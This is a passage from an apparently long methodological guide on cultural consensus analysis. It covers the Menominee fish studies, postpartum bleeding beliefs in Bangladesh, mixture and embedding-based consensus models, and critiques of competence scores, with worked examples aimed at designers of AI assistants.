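In one task, 15 Menominee and 15 European-American experts considered 21 kinds of fish, two at a time, and said whether each affected the other. The experts went through all 420 possible effects in about an hour. Menominee experts reported 62% of them and European-Americans 46%. Most of the commonly reported effects were common in both groups, and nearly all the rest were common only among the Menominee.

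The groups agreed about simple food chains but differed, mainly over young fish and effects that run both ways. For example, European-American experts were likely to say that northern pike eat walleyes without adding that a large walleye may eat a small pike. They seemed to be picturing adult fish, which are the ones anglers want.

The answers about two-way relations show that a shared habit of answering "no" can look like consensus in real data too. Their eigenvalue ratio was 15.1, but it fell to 1.2 after the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from each person's overall rate of answering "yes". No answer key for these relations fitted the whole sample or either group alone. Still, 69% of pairs of Menominee experts agreed more than chance predicts, compared with about half expected by luck.

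In the next experiment, 14 experts from each group sorted 40 kinds of fish by where they live and could put the same fish in several piles. This time the ratio was 9.5, the first factor explained 72% of the variance, and residual agreement was no higher within groups than between them. The European-Americans gave much the same answers as the Menominee when asked directly about habitat.

Finally, the researchers repeated 34 of the pairs about a year later, allowing roughly 30 seconds for each instead of 6 to 10. The average number of relations reported changed as follows:

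| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Menominee | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| European-American | 17.3 | 29.3 |

The European-Americans' extra answers were largely about two-way relations and fish that eat other fish's eggs. Medin and colleagues infer that the groups know nearly the same things but differ in which knowledge comes to mind easily.

That seems the best reading, though the last experiment is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers added it as a filler task in a longer interview, the two rounds didn't involve exactly the same people, and some of the experts had spent an hour on such questions the year before. With 14 people in a group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in knowledge. But the habitat experiment supports the same reading and has fewer of these problems.

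The number of subcultures a designer finds can therefore depend on how quickly people have to answer. Labellers who spend a few seconds on each photograph will mostly report what comes to mind first, which may make two communities look further apart than they would in an unhurried interview. Neither result is wrong, but quick answers are probably a better guide to what users expect an assistant to mention, and slow answers to whether they would accept what it says.

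### What each group believes about the other

It might seem cheaper to ask one community what the other thinks. In their work on the local conflict over fishing, Medin and colleagues found out how badly this can go. Experts rated 17 practices from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval), and later guessed how an equally expert person from the other community would rate them. These are some of the European-Americans' guesses:

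| Practice | Menominee experts' own rating | European-Americans' guess |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a fish | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Keeping undersized fish | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Fishing on spawning beds | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Pretending to fish for suckers while hoping for a sturgeon | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The last guess is especially far off, because sturgeon have historically been sacred to the Menominee. The European-Americans were themselves more tolerant of the trick, rating it 3.6.

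The Menominee experts made mistakes too. They expected European-Americans to rank catching a trophy fish first among six reasons for fishing, but European-Americans ranked it tied for last. Still, the Menominee experts' guesses about practices were closer overall.

Both groups did accurately guess how the other community would rank 15 kinds of fish by importance. Their guesses correlated with the real rankings at 0.93 or more. So people can know which fish their neighbours value and still be wrong about what those neighbours consider decent behaviour.

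The European-Americans also agreed strongly with one another about what the Menominee think. A consensus analysis of their guesses would therefore produce a clear answer key for "Menominee values", but much of it would be wrong. A language model that has learned about a small community mainly from its neighbours' writing could easily have the same problem.

A little evidence supports the researchers' view that these errors stem from different models of nature. European-American experts who used "sport fish" as a category tended to hold more inaccurate views of the Menominee (a correlation of 0.43), and those who gave ecological reasons for their piles tended to hold fewer. The sample was small, and the researchers present this as a first attempt. Another possible explanation is that people who know more Menominee fishermen both sort more like them and judge them more accurately.

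### Small differences that matter

Subcultures can differ on only a few questions and the difference can still be important. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. One answer key fitted the 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants, with a ratio of 5.5. The other 14 people, who were professionally trained health workers, differed reliably from the traditional attendants on only 15 questions and from the lay women on 20.

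Those questions included some on which a woman's survival may depend. This table shows how many people in each group answered "yes":

| | Trained | Traditional | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| Does a retained placenta cause forceful bleeding? | 93% | 32% | 37% |
| Does firm massage of the abdomen treat a womb that hasn't closed after birth? | 93% | 24% | 37% |

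Two answer keys that differ on 20 of 234 questions still match on 91% of them, so an overall measure of agreement would barely show the difference. Sibley and colleagues found it because they compared the groups question by question. With so many comparisons, some differences would look significant by luck, so they counted a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than about 7 times in 100,000. With just 14 trained workers, a threshold this strict will miss moderate differences, so the groups probably differ on more than 20 questions.

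A designer who knows the likely groups should therefore run both tests. Residual agreement can show that a group shares something extra, and comparing the groups' answers question by question shows what it is and whether it matters.

### Models with several answer keys

Often nobody knows in advance who the groups are. A *mixture model* assumes that the informants belong to several subcultures and estimates each informant's subculture and each subculture's answer key. Anders and Batchelder published a version for true-or-false answers in 2012.

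Suppose there are two keys, A and B, which differ on 4 of 40 yes-or-no questions. An angler with a competence of 0.7 gives the answer in her own key 85% of the time. She sides with A on three of the contested questions and with B on one. The other 36 questions don't help to place her, because both keys give the same answers. The odds that she follows A are

(0.85/0.15)³⁻¹ ≈ 32 to 1,

or about 97%, if the two subcultures are equally large. If only a fifth of anglers follow A, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, or 89%.

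In practice the keys and competences are unknown too. The computer therefore tries many combinations of keys, memberships and competences, and spends most of its time on those that explain the answers well. It then assigns each angler to the subculture she belongs to in most of these combinations.

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the approach to answers on a sliding scale. In their model, an informant produces an answer in three steps:

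1. The informant's subculture has a value for the item, T.
2. The informant perceives it with some error. The typical size of the error is E × λ, where E is larger for less competent informants and λ is larger for harder items.
3. The informant converts the result, Y, into an answer, aY + b. The number a shows how much the person spreads answers out, and b shows how far they shift them towards one end.

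These calculations convert each rating x between 0 and 1 to ln[x/(1 − x)]. This scale has no upper or lower limit, so no answer can fall outside it.

Suppose Dale and Ruth belong to the same subculture, whose answer key rates walleye at 80 out of 100 as food and carp at 30. Ruth has no response bias (a = 1, b = 0), so apart from errors she answers 80 and 30. Dale bunches his answers together and shifts them upwards (a = 0.5, b = 0.5), so he answers about 77 and 52. Their answers for carp are 22 points apart, but in the model this gap can come from how Dale uses the slider, so the two can still be placed in the same subculture.

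For ratings on a fixed set of steps, such as 1 to 7, designers can use a related model from *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015). The free software package CCTpack handles all three kinds of answer, and *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) explains how to use it.

### Choosing the number of keys

The model of Anders and colleagues needs to know how many subcultures to look for. The eigenvalues give a starting point, because under the model the correlation between two informants is a product of three others:

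(first informant with own key) × (second informant with own key) × (first key with second key).

If two informants each correlate at 0.8 with their own key, they correlate with each other at 0.64 when they share a key and at 0.32 when their keys correlate at 0.5. Differences like this produce a second large eigenvalue, and the number of large eigenvalues tends to match the number of keys.

Anders and colleagues recommend roughly the following procedure:

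1. Correlate everyone's answers and plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Count those that come before the slow, steady decline.
2. Fit models with about that many keys, and with slightly more and fewer.
3. Use each fitted model to generate 500 artificial datasets, and compare their eigenvalues with the real ones.
4. Keep the smallest number of keys that reproduces the real pattern.

In a test on artificial data with three subcultures of 20 people each, models with one or two answer keys failed to reproduce all three large eigenvalues. The model with three keys reproduced them and put everyone in the right subculture. A model with four keys also fit the data, but it left the fourth subculture empty.

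A second check is whether items differ in difficulty. If they do, people's answers will vary more on some items than on others, even after allowing for response bias. Designers can compare this unevenness in the artificial and real data, and let difficulty vary between items if the two don't match.

Anders and colleagues asked 66 people online how important 30 habits are for good health, and settled on three subcultures with 39, 14 and 13 members. The largest cared least about avoiding genetically modified food. The other two wanted to avoid it, but one was more opposed to animal products and the other favoured them.

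The evidence for more than one key is fairly good, but it's less clear that there were three. On a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better, one key scored 9,044, the better two-key model 9,001, and three keys 8,996. That two-key model failed the check on unevenness. A two-key model that let difficulty vary passed, but it underestimated the second eigenvalue. The researchers judged the match by eye, so another team might reasonably have chosen two keys.

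The eigenvalues can also fail to reveal a subculture. In the example above, if two keys correlate at 0.95, informants with different keys correlate at 0.61 and those who share a key correlate at 0.64, a difference that noise can easily obscure. Small subcultures are also hard to detect because they account for little of the variation. So a group that differs from everyone else only about suckers will probably go unnoticed unless the designer already suspects it exists and tests for residual agreement.

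### Predicting answers to new items

In all these models, a key is a list of answers to the questions people were asked. If nobody rated the redhorse, a relative of the white sucker, the key has no answer for it. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) replaces the list with a rule that can be applied to new items. The model is called infinite Deep Latent Construct Cultural Consensus Theory (iDLC-CCT).

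The rule uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a word, sentence or image. Similar things usually have similar embeddings. Each subculture has its own weight for every number in the list, and its answer for an item is the weighted sum:

T = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

where the φs are the item's embedding and the ws are the subculture's weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each fish has an embedding of just two numbers. From ratings of other fish, the model has learned weights of −2 and 2 for one subculture, and 1 and 2 for another. Converted back to a scale from 0 to 100, the predicted ratings are:

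| | Embedding | First subculture | Second subculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook trout | 0.2, 0.9 | 80 | 88 |
| White sucker | 0.9, 0.2 | 20 | 79 |
| Redhorse (nobody rated it) | 0.8, 0.3 | 27 | 80 |

The model predicts that the subcultures will disagree about the redhorse because the redhorse's embedding is close to the white sucker's. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, often more than the number of rated items, so the model keeps the weights small unless the ratings support larger ones.

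The model also estimates the number of subcultures, using a method called *stick-breaking*. The method treats the whole population as a stick, breaks off a random fraction for the first subculture, then a random fraction of what is left for the second, and so on. If the average fraction is a half, the expected shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on. In principle this never ends, but most later pieces are tiny, and a subculture counts only if the model assigns somebody to it based on their answers. The number of subcultures also depends on the researchers' choices, because they set a maximum and their assumptions about the fractions affect how readily new subcultures appear.

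### How well the predictions work

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of judgements, covering jokes, first impressions of computer-generated faces, the effectiveness of leaders, the healthiness of foods, and the riskiness of technologies and activities. The sets varied greatly in size, with 5,000 internet users judging the jokes and 19 experts judging the foods. The researchers fitted the model to about 80% of the items in most sets and tested its predictions on the rest.

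R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, averaged 0.41 with several subcultures and 0.33 when the same model had only one answer key. An ordinary consensus model without embeddings scored close to zero because it had no information about the new items. The model that allowed several subcultures found 4.8 on average and more than one in every set, though in 23 of the 40 sets a single subculture contained at least half the people.

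The averages hide large differences:

| Judgement | Subcultures | R² with one key | R² with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| How funny is this joke? | 12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| How healthy is this food? (experts) | 2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| How healthy is this food? (lay people) | 2 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| How effective is this person as a leader? | 7 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| How trustworthy is this face? | 8 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
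| Does this face have long hair? | 7 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Dividing people into twelve groups by sense of humour made no visible difference to predictions about new jokes, so a designer would have little reason to build anything around these subcultures. Dividing people into subcultures gave a small but real improvement in predictions about leaders and faces. Most of the improvement over ordinary consensus models came from the embeddings, which the version with one answer key also uses.

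The embeddings help most when data are scarce. In the leadership data, 210 people rated 293 individuals. When the researchers fitted the model to only 10% of those individuals, R² was still 0.17, about half its value with 80%. The model did as well with 65% as with 80%. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the individuals, R² fell to zero, so the model was relying on what the embeddings contain.

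This could save a designer a lot of interviewing. Anglers could rate 50 kinds of fish, and the model could estimate each subculture's ratings of the others. But the embeddings come from a network with its own conceptual scheme. If the network represents suckers and carp as similar, the model will tend to predict that a community that dislikes carp also dislikes suckers, even if that community smokes and eats suckers. A designer should therefore have members of each subculture rate some of the predicted items, especially contested ones.

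Fitting the full model is slow with many people, so Gürkan and Suchow also describe a shortcut. It starts with everyone in one subculture and estimates that subculture's key. It then finds the person whose answers correlate least with the key. If the correlation is below a chosen threshold, it starts a new subculture from that person's answers. It then moves everyone to the subculture they match best, re-estimates the keys, and repeats the process until nobody falls below the threshold. The shortcut is easy to understand and run, but a higher threshold produces more subcultures, and a careless person who matches nobody can become a subculture of one.

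### Response habits that look like subcultures

The seven hair-length groups probably arose because some raters called shoulder-length hair long and others didn't, or because some treated the slider as a yes-or-no switch. The groups were useful for predicting ratings, since R² more than doubled, but "subculture" seems the wrong word for them.

The models include response bias to avoid this, but doing so solves only part of the problem. Anders and colleagues had to fix the average bias in every subculture at a neutral value, because otherwise the equations have no unique solution. The model can therefore detect that Dale rates fish higher than the rest of his subculture does, but if a whole cluster rates everything 10 points too high, it will add those 10 points to the cluster's answer key.

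Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used a version of their model without embeddings to analyse 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 survey questions. They found four clusters of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller clusters was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. These two clusters could be optimists and pessimists, but they could also include people who mostly ticked the same end of a four-point scale whatever the question.

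To check whether two clusters have different conceptual schemes, a designer can compare how they rank the items. If the order is the same and one cluster's ratings are higher throughout, the difference may be one of style or general mood, and it would be rash to conclude that their schemes differ. The keys in the health survey had correlations between 0.56 and 0.68, so those clusters did rank some habits differently. Reversing the wording of some questions and including a few with known answers also helps. For example, someone who rates a minnow as nearly as heavy as a sturgeon is probably bunching answers together.

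The number of subcultures a model finds also depends on what it assumes about individuals. In the leadership data, Gürkan and Suchow report seven subcultures in one analysis and six in another. The number rose to ten when they assumed everyone was equally competent, presumably because the model then treated differences in skill as differences between groups. It fell to one when they assumed everyone spread their answers equally widely. They infer that allowing for how people use the scale may help reveal group differences. It could equally mean that the groups in this dataset depend on a technical choice. Designers should try several versions of a model and be wary of subcultures that appear in only one.

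### Too few questions or people

We can tell which subculture someone belongs to only from questions on which the answer keys differ. An angler with a competence of 0.7 will give the other side's answer to such a question 15% of the time, so a model with only one contested question would misplace about 15% of these anglers. With four contested questions, about 1% would mostly give the other side's answers, and another 10% would split evenly. Even a survey with 200 questions about fish can therefore have too few to place anglers reliably if only one of them is about suckers.

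Anders and colleagues report that in simulations their model could recover subcultures with as few as 6 members when there were 30 questions, or 25 members when there were 9 questions. The simulated people answered exactly as the model assumes, so real surveys will usually need more members per subculture and more questions.

A small cluster can also come from people who influenced one another. Six friends who fill in a form together, or who agree beforehand to push a particular answer, will look much like a subculture. Gürkan and Suchow say it's an open question how well their model would withstand deliberate manipulation. One precaution is to recruit a new sample, preferably through different contacts, and see whether the same cluster reappears.

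Even when a cluster is real, its share of a sample may be a poor guide to its share of the population. In the health survey, 13 of the 66 people belonged to the smallest subculture, but they had all found the survey through a link online, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of the public thinks the way that subculture does.

### People who hold two schemes

These mixture models assign each person to exactly one subculture, but Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that people often move between several. The European-American fish experts, for example, sorted fish by family or use when left to themselves, and by habitat when asked to.

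The women and traditional attendants in Bangladesh also combined different ideas. 89% of them thought the family should go to a traditional healer when malevolent spirits cause the bleeding, and 93% thought the family should go to a qualified doctor when a retained placenta causes it. It would be misleading to classify them under "traditional medicine" and have an assistant assume that they reject hospitals.

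In *When there is more than one answer key*, an earlier article on the same research, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) identified two cultural models, one associated with traditional attendants and the other with trained ones. They treat the number of models and how much each person draws on each one as separate questions. This approach is a better starting point for an assistant than giving each user a single label.

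A mixture model tends to underestimate the competence of people who use both answer keys. Suppose a traditional attendant has taken a course and now answers half the contested questions from each key. The model will assign her to one subculture and lower its estimate of her competence, although she may know both keys better than anyone else in the survey. Designers can look for people whose membership is uncertain, or who do well on the uncontested questions and badly on the contested ones, and ask them when they would use each answer.

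### Clusters are not ethnic groups

Naming a cluster after its most common nationality or ethnic group can mislead, because that group may not explain why the members agree. Gürkan and Suchow found that raters' demographic characteristics did little to explain which leadership subculture they belonged to. In Bangladesh, the groups that disagreed about spirits and placentas were both mostly Muslim and lived in the same area, but they differed in medical training, and also in schooling and income.

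Even when ethnicity predicts something, it can be a poor guide to individuals. If an assistant assumed that all the Menominee fish experts and none of the European-American ones would mention rivers, streams, lakes or ponds when explaining how they sorted fish, it would be wrong about 7 of the 32 experts in the study. The Menominee experts also varied more than the European-Americans did. Their scores on the shared key ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, so some of them sorted much as the typical European-American did.

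The Menominee experts' ratings of spearfishing for walleye also averaged 4.0 out of 7 because some experts strongly approved and others strongly disapproved. Opponents said that spearing kills females and wastes their eggs, while supporters said that they spear only males.

Medin and colleagues prefer to study a culture as a "statistical distribution" of ideas in a population, and they reject the idea that it is one theory all its members hold. On that view, "Menominee" and "European-American" are reasonable places to start looking for differences, but a designer who wants to know how a particular angler classifies suckers still has to ask that angler.

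## Check whether competence means knowledge or conformity

A competence score of 0.8 is calculated only from how often a person's answers match other people's, without an answer key. Treating it as a measure of knowledge requires inferring that people who agree with others do so because they have learned the group's answers, and that those answers are true. An angler may score highly because he knows exactly what his neighbours believe about suckers and trout eggs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

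### Agreement and the group's own answers

Boster's study of Aguaruna manioc names supports the first inference, because the people who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves on a retest. Someone who guesses should match neither other people's answers nor their own earlier ones, so lucky guessing can't explain much of the agreement.

But a retest can't detect a consistent mistake. A man who learned the wrong name for one variety from his grandmother will give the same wrong answer every time. Romney and colleagues report that Boster also found that women in the same kin and residential groups answered more alike than unrelated women, probably because they had learned from one another. A woman with many relatives in the sample could therefore look more competent than an equally knowledgeable woman with none.

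The method works well for names, because a name for a manioc plant is correct if Aguaruna speakers use it, so agreement among nearly all of them leaves little room for error. The same is true of whether local anglers disapprove of selling fish, but a whole town can be wrong about whether suckers ruin the trout fishing. For each survey question, it helps to ask whether everyone in the group could be mistaken. A high score is reasonable evidence of knowledge if they couldn't be, but otherwise the designer needs some evidence from outside the group.

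### When agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement can be good evidence about facts too. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated people of varying ability who answered independently and without bias, meaning their errors didn't lean towards the same wrong answer. Answers that more people shared were more likely to be correct, whatever the size of the group or the mix of abilities. People who gave widely shared answers also tended to be more competent, but that relationship ranged from very weak to very strong.

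A small example shows why the two differ. Suppose 20 anglers answer a yes-or-no question. Half are experts, who are right 95% of the time, and half are beginners, who are right 65% of the time. The majority is more than 99% likely to be right. But learning that Walt sided with the majority raises the probability that he is an expert only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.65) ≈ 59%,

because most beginners got the question right as well. If all 20 were equally able, siding with the minority would just be bad luck. A designer needs many questions to learn much about Walt.

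In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the United Kingdom, Pfänder and colleagues found that participants judged informants who agreed with one another to be more accurate and more competent, even when they knew nothing else about the informants. These inferences were weaker when the informants were systematically biased, so people can allow for bias to some extent.

The consensus model can't make that allowance. If three anglers in a group of forty copied a mistake from the same guidebook, their extra agreement might show up in the residuals. If all forty copied it, the mistake would be in the answer key, and an angler who knew better would lose points for answering correctly.

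### The perfect conformist

Suppose that a group of anglers is wrong about 4 of 40 yes-or-no questions. Dale, who has worked on the river all his life, gets all 40 right. A newcomer who has never caught a fish repeats the group's answers to 39 of them, which he learned by listening carefully in the bait shop. Dale matches the group on 36 questions, so his competence is 0.80, while the newcomer's is 0.95. The newcomer's answers would get a weight of about 3.7 and Dale's about 2.2, so if they disagreed about the trout eggs, the model would favour the newcomer's answer.

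Repeating Boster's test wouldn't expose the newcomer. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, reports the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's point that people who follow cultural standards without question will tend to give the normal answer consistently and without hesitation. They would do well on a retest for the same reason they do well on the first.

The designer might expose him by asking for his reasons, or by asking about a fish or a situation that nobody in the bait shop talks about. It also helps to ask each person both what they think and what most people nearby would say. If Ruth thinks suckers are worth keeping but knows that most local anglers call them garbage, her two answers will differ, and an assistant may need both.

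Competence doesn't have to mean practical skill either. Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues, in *Measuring Traditional Ecological Knowledge*, compared the two among the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon. They found no association between people's knowledge, as consensus analysis measured it, and their skill at making arrows or bags. Someone can describe an arrow correctly and still make one badly, so it would be a mistake to pick the highest scorer to teach the craft.

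### A minority that looks ignorant

People can also get low scores because they know a different answer key. Suppose 100 anglers answer 40 true-or-false questions. Ninety follow key A and ten follow key B. The keys agree on 36 questions and differ on the other 4. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own key, so each person gives that key's answer 90% of the time.

Two anglers who follow the same key match if both give its answer or both miss it:

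0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, for a corrected match of 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

Two anglers who follow different keys match on 82% of the 36 shared questions but only 18% of the other 4. Across all 40 questions they match on 75.6%, which gives a corrected match of 0.512.

Now fit a single answer key to all 100. Let a be the score of each majority angler, b the score of each minority angler and λ an eigenvalue. Without random noise, and with squared competences on the diagonal of the table, the scores satisfy

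λa = 90 × 0.64a + 10 × 0.512b

λb = 90 × 0.512a + 10 × 0.64b.

The two solutions for λ are about 61.9 and 2.1, so the eigenvalue ratio is about 29. Chance matches in a real survey of 40 questions would lower it to roughly 20, which still passes easily. The scores for the first solution are all positive, at 0.80 for the majority and 0.66 for the minority.

With two equal camps, the same keys would give a ratio of only 9. The ratio rises as the second camp gets smaller, so a very high ratio is no reason to stop looking for a minority.

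The minority's answers then disappear from the key. On a typical contested question, 81 of the majority and 1 of the minority give key A's answer, while 9 of each group give key B's. After weighting, the model's probability for key B's answer is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. The lower weight for minority anglers hardly matters here, because key B's answer would have lost a simple vote by 82 to 18. But the vote count would at least show that 18 people disagreed, which the answer key and its confidence levels don't.

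The scores also invite a wrong explanation. A designer who sees 0.66 may conclude that these ten anglers know less about fish, when they know their own key exactly as well as the others know theirs. It helps to look at where their answers depart from key A:

| Expected departures from key A | Someone who knows key A less well | Minority angler |
|---|---|---|
| On the 36 shared questions | 6.1 | 3.6 |
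| On the 4 contested questions | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Total | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The totals are nearly the same, but half of the minority angler's departures from the key fall on four questions, and the other nine minority anglers depart on the same four. Their residual agreement with one another is 0.64 − 0.66² ≈ 0.20, while ten people who simply knew less would have almost none. A model with several answer keys may also separate the groups. Before discounting anybody's answers, a designer should list the questions on which each low scorer departs from the key and check whether the low scorers depart on the same ones.

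### Bleeding after childbirth in Matlab

Sibley and colleagues interviewed 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants in Matlab, Bangladesh. Their answers passed the one-factor test, with an average competence of 0.59. But a high score meant only that a woman gave the usual local answers, such as that malevolent spirits cause life-threatening bleeding. The professionally trained workers all rejected that answer, and nearly all recommended massage for a womb that hasn't closed, which most of the others didn't.

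Out of the 234 questions, these are some others on which the trained workers differed reliably from one or both of the other groups:

| | Trained | Traditional | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a retained placenta cause life-threatening bleeding? | 100% | 30% | 45% |
| Does putting the baby to the breast at once treat a womb that hasn't closed? | 93% | 32% | 26% |
| Must a woman bleed out old blood after birth to be healthy? | 29% | 95% | 92% |
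| Are women who have had many children at greater risk of life-threatening bleeding? | 100% | 32% | 14% |

The researchers left the trained workers out when they fitted the answer key. Suppose they had instead scored a midwife against the local key, and she would have had a competence of 0.8 but for 20 questions on which her training had reversed her answers. Her score would have been

0.8 × (214 − 20)/234 ≈ 0.66.

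What she knew about massage and the placenta would have counted against her, and she would have seemed to know less about childbirth than a neighbour who blamed spirits.

We should believe the trained workers about massage because of medical evidence about what stops bleeding, which no survey of beliefs can provide. The workers agreed with one another more than the other groups did, but they had been through similar training and would probably have agreed even if it had been wrong. Whether medical categories should therefore determine what an assistant says is a separate question.

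### Finding the second answer key

Hruschka and colleagues divide the problem of a second answer key into three questions: whether there is more than one cultural model, how the models differ, and how much each person draws on each model. The Matlab data show how a designer might answer them.

Researchers can test whether there is more than one model by comparing how often pairs of people agree. In the analysis by Sibley and colleagues, trained workers matched one another on 78% of the questions and traditional attendants on 69%, against 67% for unrelated pairs. Each person appears in many pairs, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The researchers instead used a *quadratic assignment procedure*, which, roughly, shuffles the people in the table of agreement many times and counts how often a shuffled table shows as large a difference between groups as the real one.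 They also controlled for age, education, number of births and who did the interview. Both differences were statistically significant, but the gap of two percentage points between traditional attendants and unrelated pairs is a weak basis for a separate scheme.

Comparing the groups question by question can show how the models differ. The traditional attendants and lay women did not differ reliably on any of the 234 questions, so one answer key for both seems reasonable.

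If a traditional attendant draws on both answer keys, recording which one she follows on each contested question is more informative than giving her a single score, because she may have learned about the placenta but not about massage.

### What people say and what they do

A shared answer may have little influence on what people do. Sibley and colleagues also collected accounts of 18 women who had bled heavily after giving birth. Spirits came up as a cause of excessive bleeding in only one account, and families sought spiritual treatment from a traditional healer in only two. The researchers therefore question whether belief in spirits delays emergency care.

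Perhaps people repeat what everyone says about spirits when an interviewer asks a general question, but think of other causes when a relative is bleeding in front of them. Or they may sincerely believe that spirits cause some bleeding, just not in these cases. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and 18 accounts are too few to show which is right.

Another shared belief, that bleeding was normal and cleansed the womb, does seem to have been dangerous, because it led families to wait in several cases. One woman's relatives said they didn't realise she could die until she fell unconscious. When asked how much blood loss at birth is life-threatening, the 135 informants gave answers that varied widely but averaged about 2.65 litres. Doctors diagnose a haemorrhage at half a litre. An assistant that had learned the local answer key perfectly could tell the family of a haemorrhaging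 woman to wait.

### Aunger's objections

Aunger thinks that consensus analysis can't reliably describe what a group believes. He tested it on interviews about food avoidance with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He repeated the standard analysis with changes that another fieldworker might have made, such as leaving out the youngest people, choosing other questions or coding the answers differently.

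A person's competence depended on who else was in the sample, and the answer keys also changed significantly. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group produced keys that varied almost as much as keys from different ethnic groups. Aunger could also fairly easily construct a sample that failed the test, although his other analyses indicated a consensus.

We should expect that last result, since competence measures agreement with the other people in the sample. In the constructed example, the ten minority anglers score 0.66 when the designer analyses everyone together and 0.80 when she analyses them alone. So a designer can't store "competence: 0.66" in Ruth's profile as though it were a fact about Ruth.

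The comparison between ethnic groups is less damaging than it sounds, because if neighbouring groups avoid mostly the same foods, samples from different groups should vary only slightly more than samples from one. Aunger acknowledges that he broke some of the unwritten rules of consensus analysis, for example by recoding some data as missing, and that referees objected to his procedures. He replies that those rules don't cover every decision a researcher makes, which seems fair. A designer can turn his criticism into a routine check by leaving out a random fifth of the people, then a random fifth of the questions, rerunning the analysis several times, and removing from the key any answers that keep changing.

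Romney and colleagues had already said in 1986 that the model doesn't apply when its assumptions fail, and may then give false or nonsensical answers. They expected the one-factor test to reveal most such failures. That is a good defence when the data fail the test, as they did for hot and cold medicines in Guatemala, but it doesn't help a minority when the data for the whole group pass.

Aunger also argues that agreement is a poor sign of a shared tradition. Beliefs about "hot" and "cold" foods descend from ancient Greek medicine, and people must have learned them from one another, yet groups that hold them often fail the test. He reports that Boster and Weller found the opposite among Americans, who have no such system but classified foods as hot or cold as consistently as people who do. The Americans were apparently thinking of how spicy a food is or how warm it is when served.

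Part of this dispute is about the word "culture". Aunger calls a belief cultural if people learned it from others, while Romney and colleagues care whether people share it. If both sides stopped using the word, they could probably agree about what the Americans did. But an assistant still needs to know why people agree. It might use the American answers to predict that another American will call chili hot, but those answers wouldn't justify advising that person to treat a "cold" illness with chili.

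Aunger's objection to competence scores is harder to answer. Earlier studies had found that high scorers tended to have more schooling, higher intelligence, a central place in social networks or a recognised role as keepers of tradition, and researchers took this as evidence that the scores measure expertise. Aunger found none of these patterns in the Ituri. He also cites D'Andrade's observation that people who give the most common responses in word-association tests tend to have the same desirable qualities, even though those tests have no right answers. So even if the best-educated anglers scored highest, that wouldn't show that the scores measure knowledge of fish.

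Aunger also objects to replacing an individual's answer with the group's. He criticises a 1996 article in which Romney and others claimed that a group's shared picture of kinship terms is a better estimate of what one person thinks than that person's own responses, because individual responses contain so much error. This can be true for people who share the key. In the angler example, key A correctly predicts 90% of a minority angler's answers to the 36 shared questions, but only 10% of the answers to the other 4. An assistant that "corrects" a user's answers towards the group's would therefore be most wrong about the user's views where they differ from the group's.

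Finally, people may go along with an answer because it suits someone powerful. Aunger cites the anthropologist Roger Keesing's warning that people may share values only superficially, and that those values may serve some people at others' expense. On this view, the more interesting question is who created the consensus. If everyone who depends on a fishing guide for work agrees with the guide, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the guide's opinion.

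Aunger would rather describe how beliefs vary within a group and study how people pass them on. Keeping the full distribution of answers would have preserved the 82-to-18 split among the anglers, but it wouldn't show which side was right. Asking people where they learned an answer might help, because twenty people who all read the same pamphlet are closer to one independent source than to twenty.

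### Differences that are only luck

Sometimes a low score doesn't even mean that someone agrees less with the group. According to *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013), Weller showed that the model gives equally competent people different competence scores, sometimes substantially different ones.

Suppose 20 anglers share one answer key and each has a competence of exactly 0.8, which gives them a 90% chance of matching the key on any of 40 yes-or-no questions. By luck alone, the best of them will typically miss one question and the worst will miss eight. Even if the designer knew the key, the anglers' estimated competence would then range from 0.60 to 0.95, and the designer could mistake two equally competent anglers for a beginner and an expert.

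*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* proposes a test of the hypothesis that everyone is equally competent. It gives tables of cutoffs for datasets with various characteristics, so researchers can decide whether individual differences are worth analysing.

A rough calculation shows why the number of questions matters. If everyone has a probability p of giving the key's answer to each of n yes-or-no questions, luck alone gives their competence scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about

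2 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

The 41 California students had an average competence of 0.54, so p was about 0.77. With 40 questions, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the observed one was 0.17. The ratio of their squares suggests that luck could account for about 60% of the variance in the students' scores. In Matlab, with 234 questions, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the observed one was 0.15, so luck could account for only about an eighth of the variance.

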